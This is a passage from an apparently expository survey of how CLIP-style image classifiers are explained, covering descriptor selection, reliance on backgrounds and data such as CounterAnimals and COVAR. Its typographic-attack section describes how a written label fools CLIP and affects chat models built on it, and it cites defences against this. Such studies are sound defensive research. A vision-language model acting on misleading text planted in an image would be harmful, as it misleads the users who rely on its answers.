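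PEEB, a classifier built by Pham and colleagues, does depend on its descriptors. It finds 12 parts of a bird, compares each with a description of that part and adds up the match scores. It needed extra training on a large collection of bird pictures. Its accuracy was 64.3% with the correct descriptors and 0.9% with mixed-up ones. An explanation based on PEEB's descriptors therefore at least refers to text the classifier needs, which is hard to claim for CLIP when the prompts include class names.

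### Choosing descriptors that separate the classes

Perhaps CLIP can use attributes, but GPT-3 lists the wrong ones. Parrots and sparrows both have feathers, so "feathers" can't help tell them apart. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and proposes a test that removes the benefit of averaging over many versions of the name. Each class gets one prompt with its name, such as "a photo of a boat", and several descriptors without it, such as "a curved hull", so random text in a descriptor can no longer give the name a new context. The total score is a weighted sum of the name's score and the descriptors' average.

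Their method for choosing descriptors works in three steps:

1. CLIP finds the three most likely classes for a picture from the names alone.
2. For each of these classes, the method looks up how well every descriptor in a shared pool matches labelled example pictures of that class and of its two rivals.
3. It keeps the five descriptors with the largest average advantage over the rivals, and uses them to choose among the three classes.

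For the boat, this could discard "near water", which fits the jetty equally well, and keep "a curved hull". With ViT-B/32 and the descriptors from Menon and Vondrick's method as the pool, the results were:

| Descriptors | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite | Textures | Flowers | Average of 7 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (name only) | 61.9% | 51.7% | 40.9% | 43.1% | 62.8% | 50.6% |
| Assigned at random | 61.9% | 52.0% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
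| As the language model assigned them | 62.0% | 51.8% | 43.3% | 43.1% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| Selected by Ma and colleagues | 62.6% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 47.2% | 66.4% | 54.0% |

The language model's own assignments are barely better than random ones, which supports Roth and colleagues. The selected descriptors beat random assignment by 3.3 points on average, which suggests that their meaning helps. They also pass the test that the original lists failed. With class names back in the prompts, using the best selected descriptor instead of the average changed accuracy by less than a point on birds, textures and satellite pictures, and raised it on flowers.

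Two things complicate these results. Ma and colleagues report each result at whichever weight for the name worked best, so bad descriptors do little damage because a large weight on the name outweighs them. This may be why random assignment matches the name alone so closely. More seriously, the selection uses labelled pictures, from 20 per class for flowers to 1,000 for satellite pictures. The language model's lists were made without them, so some of the gain may come from learning from examples rather than from better descriptions.

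Ma and colleagues also ran their selection on a pool labelled only "Random". It averaged 51.7%, about a third of the way from the score for the name alone to the score for the selected descriptors. On flowers, it reached 66.1%, almost as high as the real descriptors. If this pool consists of random text, nearly all the gain on flowers came from the labelled pictures. Meaningless text can still point in a useful direction in the embedding space, and labelled examples are enough to find such text.

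Gare and colleagues also select attributes with labelled pictures, and they include a similar control. Selecting five attributes per class from GPT-3's pool raised their ImageNet accuracy without class names from 15.5% to 19.4%, and a larger pool raised it to 23.8%. They then described each picture only by its similarity to 1,024 texts and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. Real attributes gave 71.1% accuracy and random strings 65.4%, compared with 73.1% for the original embedding. The attributes' meaning added nearly 6 points, but random strings did well enough that accuracy alone can't show that an attribute is the reason for an answer.

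Selected descriptors can also be odd. For the texture class "crosshatched", Ma and colleagues' method chose "stretchy and flexible" and "often surrounded by loose debris". These phrases may well help the new classifier by separating crosshatched pictures from similar ones in CLIP's embedding space, but that doesn't mean that CLIP detects debris, or that its score for the prompt "a photo of a crosshatched texture" depends on it.

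### Training a language model to raise the score

All these methods start from attributes that a language model finds sensible. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, instead let CLIP's scores shape the descriptions. Their method, Extract and Explore, asks the language model Mistral-7B 25 questions about each class and trains it by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly with pictures of that class. The reward for a description with embedding $t$ is

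$$R=\frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\cdot t-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the embeddings of the class's pictures and $\tau$ is a constant. The KL term measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and subtracting it keeps the text readable. After training, ChatGPT sorts the descriptions by whether they say anything informative about the class and whether that information concerns its appearance. It agreed with the researchers' own judgement 86% of the time on the first question and 88% on the second.

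For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions contained no useful information, and 64% of the informative ones were about something other than appearance, such as where the plant grows. For birds, 84% of the descriptions were informative, and 64% of those were about appearance. SigLIP's descriptions were mostly uninformative on five of the six datasets. They often resembled photo credits or website text such as "Click to enlarge". When asked about chihuahuas, the model trained on SigLIP's scores wrote about a pet called Huey that had died.

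These descriptions also worked as prompts. CLIP's accuracy on flowers was 63.3% with the usual 80 templates, 72.2% with only the uninformative descriptions and 73.8% with only the informative ones. Among the informative ones, those about appearance gave 66.9% and the rest gave 73.5%. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models rely significantly on non-visual and even spurious text to represent visual concepts.

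A simpler explanation is that some non-visual text may help clarify which class is meant. One description gives the lenten rose's Latin name, "Helleborus spp.", and calls it a perennial plant native to Europe. The Latin name is a second name for the class, and "plant" rules out other meanings, much as "a type of pet" does for "boxer". CLIP could benefit from both without using the reference to Europe.

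### Does high-scoring text explain ordinary predictions?

The reward depends on how well a description matches pictures of its own class, but not on how badly it matches other classes, so a higher reward doesn't always mean better classification. Suppose "click to enlarge" raises the lake photograph's score from 0.28 to 0.31 for "boat" and from 0.25 to 0.28 for "jetty". The reward rises for both classes, but the margin between them stays at 0.03. Such a phrase may just resemble the captions of web photographs in general. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing only the sets of descriptions that classify better than the 80 templates, which they found for 33 of 42 combinations of model and dataset. But they test each set as a whole, so individual phrases in it may still contribute nothing to the margins.

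The percentages also depend on the training setup. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty on the language model, the share of informative descriptions fell in most cases. The 45% for flowers therefore can't be read as the share of CLIP's evidence that is spurious. The researchers also advise caution because reinforcement learning can be unstable.

Even if adding a phrase does change the margins, the phrase may not explain CLIP's prediction from an ordinary prompt. The prompt "a photo of a lenten rose" doesn't mention Europe, so if adding "native to Europe" helped, that would show only how CLIP responds to a different text.

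High-scoring text is more useful as a source of guesses to test. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues noticed the website phrases in SigLIP's descriptions and added "Click to enlarge." to a standard template for dog breeds. SigLIP's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.2%, while CLIP's fell from 58.5% to 58.3%. The effect is small and comes from one dataset, but it fits the guess that SigLIP in particular gives such text high scores, and a person could have written the prompt.

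To test an attribute, it helps to vary it within one class. If a user suspects that CLIP recognises tulips by their red petals, they could compare pictures of red and yellow tulips using the prompts "a tulip with red petals" and "a tulip with yellow petals". A positive $\Delta$, the two-picture measure for edited prompts, would show that CLIP can match the colour words to the petals, but not whether it uses the colour to answer "tulip". To test that, the user would have to recolour the petals in a photograph and measure the margin between the plain prompts "a photo of a tulip" and "a photo of a rose".

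### Newer models

Much of this evidence, including Gare and colleagues' 2026 experiments, comes from OpenAI's original CLIP models. *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including SigLIP 2 and Meta's version of CLIP, MetaCLIP, on 12 satellite and aerial datasets. It compared fixed templates with longer descriptions that several language models wrote and that included the class name. The descriptions lowered accuracy in most combinations of model and dataset. For the larger SigLIP 2 model, average accuracy was 68.3% with templates written for satellite pictures and 67.9% with descriptions from Llama 3.1.

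Descriptions overtook templates when Baltzi and colleagues subtracted the average image embedding from each picture's embedding, which removes the head start that some texts have with all pictures. SigLIP 2 then reached 71.2% with descriptions and 70.0% with templates. The subtraction probably helped descriptions more because they vary more from class to class than a fixed template does, so their head starts are less equal. Part of their original disadvantage therefore came from these unequal head starts and not from what the descriptions said. Baltzi and colleagues didn't test random text, so the descriptions' lead of about one point could come from their meaning or from averaging over more varied prompts.

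## Can these methods catch a model relying on the wrong cue?

Photographs of polar bears usually contain snow, so a model can name the animal correctly from the snow alone. Researchers call a cue like this spurious because it appears with the class in the training data but isn't part of the class. Explanations ought to be most useful here, because accuracy on ordinary photographs can't reveal the problem when the snow and the bear lead to the same answer.

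### Polar bears on grass

CounterAnimals is a set of 13,100 animal photographs for comparing accuracy in usual and unusual settings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 model. For each of 45 kinds of animal whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

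The groups were based on the model's own mistakes, so its 30-point gap between them was partly built in. Other CLIP models weren't used to choose the photographs and still lost between 9 and 24 points, so the hard photographs are harder for CLIP models in general. But the background may not be the reason, because a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its whole outline visible, while one in a tree may be half hidden by branches.

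Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet also lost 8 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues point out that these losses were generally smaller than CLIP's and conclude that the dataset captures cues specific to CLIP. But the difference is modest between models with similar accuracy on the easy group. At about 85%, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15 points and an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10. At about 89%, the best CLIP model lost 9 and an ImageNet model lost 8.

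In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gap comes from the background by cutting out each animal, putting it on plain grey and cropping the picture around it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap narrowed from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that backgrounds don't cause all of it. Even the 6.5-point reduction may not all be due to removing the background, because cropping also makes distant animals larger.

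CLIP's accuracy on some classes depends heavily on the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs, and the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell further, from 96.9% to 23.1%. On the Waterbirds dataset, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022).

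### What is the 7% a share of?

*Concept Regions Matter* used heatmaps to look for the causes of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimals. For each photograph that CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified, it computed a Cluster-based Concept Importance map, made by hiding groups of image patches and measuring how far the score for the predicted class falls. It then outlined the foreground with a segmentation program and used the map's overlap with the foreground and background to classify the error as background-driven or not. For foreground errors, it used the chat model GPT-4o to judge from the class names whether the correct and predicted classes look alike.

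The paper attributes 6.23% of cases in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background, and 60.4% overall to confusion between similar classes. These can't be percentages of all the photographs, because CLIP misclassified only 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group. They must be percentages of the errors. As shares of all photographs, the background errors are

$$0.321\times6.23\%\approx2.0\%\quad\text{(easy)},\qquad 0.466\times7.26\%\approx3.4\%\quad\text{(hard)}$$

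By this count, background errors are 1.7 times as common in the hard group, although the paper calls the two original percentages nearly identical. These errors still account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy.

That is far less than the 6.5 points that disappeared when Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds. They used a larger model, which may explain some of the difference. But the heatmap diagnosis probably also misses many background effects, because a heatmap can't highlight a cue that isn't in the picture.

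The water ouzel is a small bird that lives along rivers. Suppose a photograph of one in a river scores 0.31 with "water ouzel" and 0.27 with "robin". When the bird is on gravel with no water in the picture, the ouzel score falls to 0.26 and CLIP picks "robin". The heatmap for "robin" will probably highlight the bird, since the gravel has little to do with robins. GPT-4o then judges that the two birds look alike, so the error counts as confusion between similar classes, even though CLIP would have given the right answer if the river had been there.

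A model that relies on the background can also answer correctly, and counting errors misses these cases. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel while the heatmap highlights the surrounding water.

The outlines seem reliable. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures, their average overlap with the dataset's own outlines was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the program also counted other prominent objects as foreground, so a mistake caused by a bucket next to the animal wouldn't count as background-driven. The heatmap is the weaker part of the diagnosis, because good average results in deletion tests don't guarantee that any single map is right.

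### Slugs in the living room

The paper also introduces COVAR, a dataset of ImageNet pictures with changed backgrounds. The image generator Emu2 redrew 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, each against 20 backgrounds, including a desert, a snowy landscape and a living room. On these 33,000 pictures, the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was about 24 points lower than on the originals. Accuracy fell by almost nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

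The heatmaps again linked few errors to the background. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the redrawn pictures, and the paper classed 15.6% of those errors, or 7.5% of all the pictures, as background-driven. Even if the new backgrounds caused all of the errors classed this way, they would account for less than a third of the 24 points.

Both results can be true. The drop in accuracy includes every effect of changing the picture, whereas the heatmap count includes only errors in which the new background itself supported the wrong class. If CLIP fails to recognise an ouzel because the river is gone, the error adds to the drop in accuracy but not to the heatmap count. COVAR's backgrounds are also stranger than those in CounterAnimals, where even the hard photographs show animals in places where they were actually seen.

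The image generator, Emu2, could also have caused part of the drop. Its written instructions were to edit only the background and keep the subject intact. According to the paper, this ensured that only background pixels changed, but an instruction can't guarantee that, and small changes to a slug could make it harder to recognise. A useful control would be to have Emu2 redraw each animal in its usual surroundings, because any loss of accuracy would then come from the editing.

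In further versions of the pictures, the object was smaller within a larger scene, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track at normal size but called the smaller version a freight car, which suggests that it relied on the tracks. However, a small object covers only a few patches, so the clustering may group it with its surroundings. Part of the increase could therefore come from the heatmap method.

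Newer models still make these errors. The largest SigLIP 2 model in the comparison classified 63.3% of the redrawn pictures correctly, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. But background-driven errors made up 25.3% of its mistakes, or 9.3% of all pictures, compared with 7.5% for the older model.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

Written words are easier to test than backgrounds because an experimenter can add or cover a word without changing the object. In the original experiment, Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label. Researchers now call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) quotes Goh and colleagues' description of the behavior as "reading first, looking later". In the best-known example, CLIP gave a plain apple a probability of 85.6% for "Granny Smith" and 0.4% for "iPod".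 With a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1% and "iPod" rose to 99.7%.

With CLIP's usual factor of 100, the apple first led by about $\ln(85.6/0.4)/100\approx0.05$ and then trailed by about 0.07. The label therefore moved the margin by 0.12, four times the boat's lead over the jetty in the lake photograph.

The training data helps explain why CLIP learns to read. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) found that about half the images in LAION-2B, a large public training set, contain text, and that about 30% of caption words also appear in the image. Reading those shared words is an easy way for the model to match an image with its caption.

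All three kinds of explanation can reveal the problem:

- **Scores.** A concept list for the labelled apple would put "iPod" near the top, although there is no iPod in the picture. Splitting the embedding by attention head can then show whether the evidence comes from heads that respond to writing. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* tested this by intervening on such heads in five CLIP models. Accuracy under attack improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1%.
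- **Heatmaps.** Chen and colleagues drew separate gScoreCAM maps for the apple, the iPod and the background, and found that CLIP could tell the three regions apart. They conclude that CLIP got the answer wrong only because the picture contains several objects and the task allows one label. But the picture contains an apple and a piece of paper, and neither is an iPod. The map correctly shows where the iPod score comes from, and that is the fault.
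- **Prompts.** The user can add a candidate such as "an apple with a label that says iPod". If it wins, the image embedding contains the apple as well as the word. *From What to How* (2025) found that richer prompts made CLIP more robust, particularly against written words.

Checking whether a heatmap highlights the labelled object can hide this problem. In another picture from Chen and colleagues, a RISE map covers both the suitcases and the word "baggage". They present it as a noisy map that misses the labelled object. But if the word raised the score, as "dollar" did for "doll" in the FIXLIP example, the map correctly included it.

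The effect is common in real photographs. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a second version of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's own colour. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word:

| Model | Training data | Word painted over | Word visible |
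|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

Across 99 models, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. Each pair of photographs differs only in the writing, so the word must have caused the loss. Causation is much harder to establish with CounterAnimals. However, the word on the note is always one of the two answers, which makes the attack as easy as possible.

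OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right less than half the time, while a model of the same design trained on other data was right three times out of four. How training data is selected also seems to matter. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different selections from the same collection. With the word visible, accuracy was 89% for the model trained on unfiltered data and 71% for the one trained on pairs that an existing CLIP model had picked by similarity score. That makes sense, because a picture that contains its own caption tends to get a high score.

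This weakness also affects chat models that use CLIP as their vision encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that intervening on the encoder made several of these models substantially better at answering questions about pictures with misleading text.

### One bird, three methods

The water ouzel shows how the methods can work together. Suppose CLIP correctly identifies the ouzel in the river with a margin of 0.04 over "robin", and we suspect that the water is responsible. Each method gives a prediction that could turn out wrong:

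| Method | Prediction | Result that would refute it | Image edit that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the margin into named concepts | "Water" and "river" together add about 0.05 to the margin | They add about zero | Replace the river with gravel and leave the bird's pixels unchanged. The margin should fall by about 0.05 |
| Draw a heatmap of the margin | The water has positive values | The water is near zero and the bird accounts for the whole margin | Replace the water with another stretch of river, then with gravel. Only the gravel should lower the margin much |
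| Change the bird's name | The river raises "water ouzel" more than it raises "dipper", another name for the same bird | It raises both names equally | Score the bird on the river and on gravel with both names |

The dictionary may represent the river with other words, such as "rocks" or "wet", so it's best to choose the list of water-related concepts before looking at the contributions. If the edit lowers the margin by 0.05 but the listed concepts add up to only 0.01, the suspicion was right, but those concepts explain only part of the effect.

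The second stretch of river is a control for the heatmap. If editing it also lowers the margin, the cause may be the editing itself or information about the bird stored in the water patches, so the heatmap hasn't shown that CLIP uses the water as evidence.

The prompt test can help explain why water affects the score. CLIP may have learned that this bird lives by rivers, or it may be matching the word "water" in the name. *From What to How* lists compound names such as "Egyptian cat" among CLIP's recurring sources of error, so the second explanation is realistic. A fair test would compare "a water ouzel, a type of bird" with "a dipper, a type of bird", specifying the bird because "dipper" can also mean a ladle. If moving the bird from the river to gravel lowers the first score by 0.05 and the second by 0.01, most of the effect comes from the wording. The user should also check that CLIP associates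 "dipper" with the bird, since the score for an unfamiliar name might barely change whatever the image shows.

Two more pictures, of a robin in each setting, would complete the experiment. With invented numbers, the margins of "water ouzel" over "robin" might be:

| Bird | In the river | On gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Water ouzel | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Robin | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Across the four pictures, changing the background moves the margin by 0.05 for either bird, and changing the bird moves it by 0.03 in either setting. CLIP's result therefore depends on both the bird and the background, but more on the background. It labels both birds correctly in their usual places but mislabels the ouzel on gravel and the robin in the river.

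Some of this evidence exists for real ouzels. In CounterAnimals, water is the easy background for the species and ground is the hard one. In COVAR, accuracy for ouzels fell by more than 50 points, although Emu2 may have altered the birds. *Concept Regions Matter* lists "water ouzel" among CLIP's most frequent answers for pictures with a rocky shore. Wrong "water ouzel" answers for other animals would be good evidence, but the pictures also included real ouzels, and the list doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones.

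### Finding a cue nobody suspected

The ouzel test requires someone to suspect a wrong cue first. *From What to How* looked for suspects with an automatic search, which flagged internal components that contributed more than expected to confident predictions. People then inspected the concepts behind these components and found more than 220 failure cases, which involved ambiguous names such as "crane", compound names, writing in the picture and misleading visual cues. The explanations helped by narrowing down what people had to check.

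In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people without machine learning expertise to find the wrong cues that image classifiers relied on. The classifiers were built by further training models such as CLIP on labelled pictures. Participants compared pictures of one class that the classifier had got right with pictures it had got wrong, then completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP scored how well every picture matched their phrase. The system split the pictures at a threshold score and showed how well the phrase separated the errors from the correct answers, so participants could improve their wording and try again.

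Lee and colleagues used the phrases to change how much each training picture counted, then retrained the classifiers. Accuracy on the group of pictures the classifiers handled worst rose by an average of 17.1% over two datasets, after a few minutes of work per person. In a separate test on ImageNet, an expert used the system to find 31 groups of pictures that the classifier handled badly. Retraining raised the average worst-case accuracy across these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%.

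The participants explained the errors by comparing pictures, without heatmaps, and checked their guesses with similarity scores. The study doesn't show that a heatmap would have helped them. The method depends on CLIP recognising the suspected cue, which is a reasonable assumption for "water" but a doubtful one for a phrase such as "no water". It also needs pictures in which the cue leads to mistakes. If every ouzel in the collection stood in a river, the classifier could label them all correctly, and the participants would have no errors to explain.
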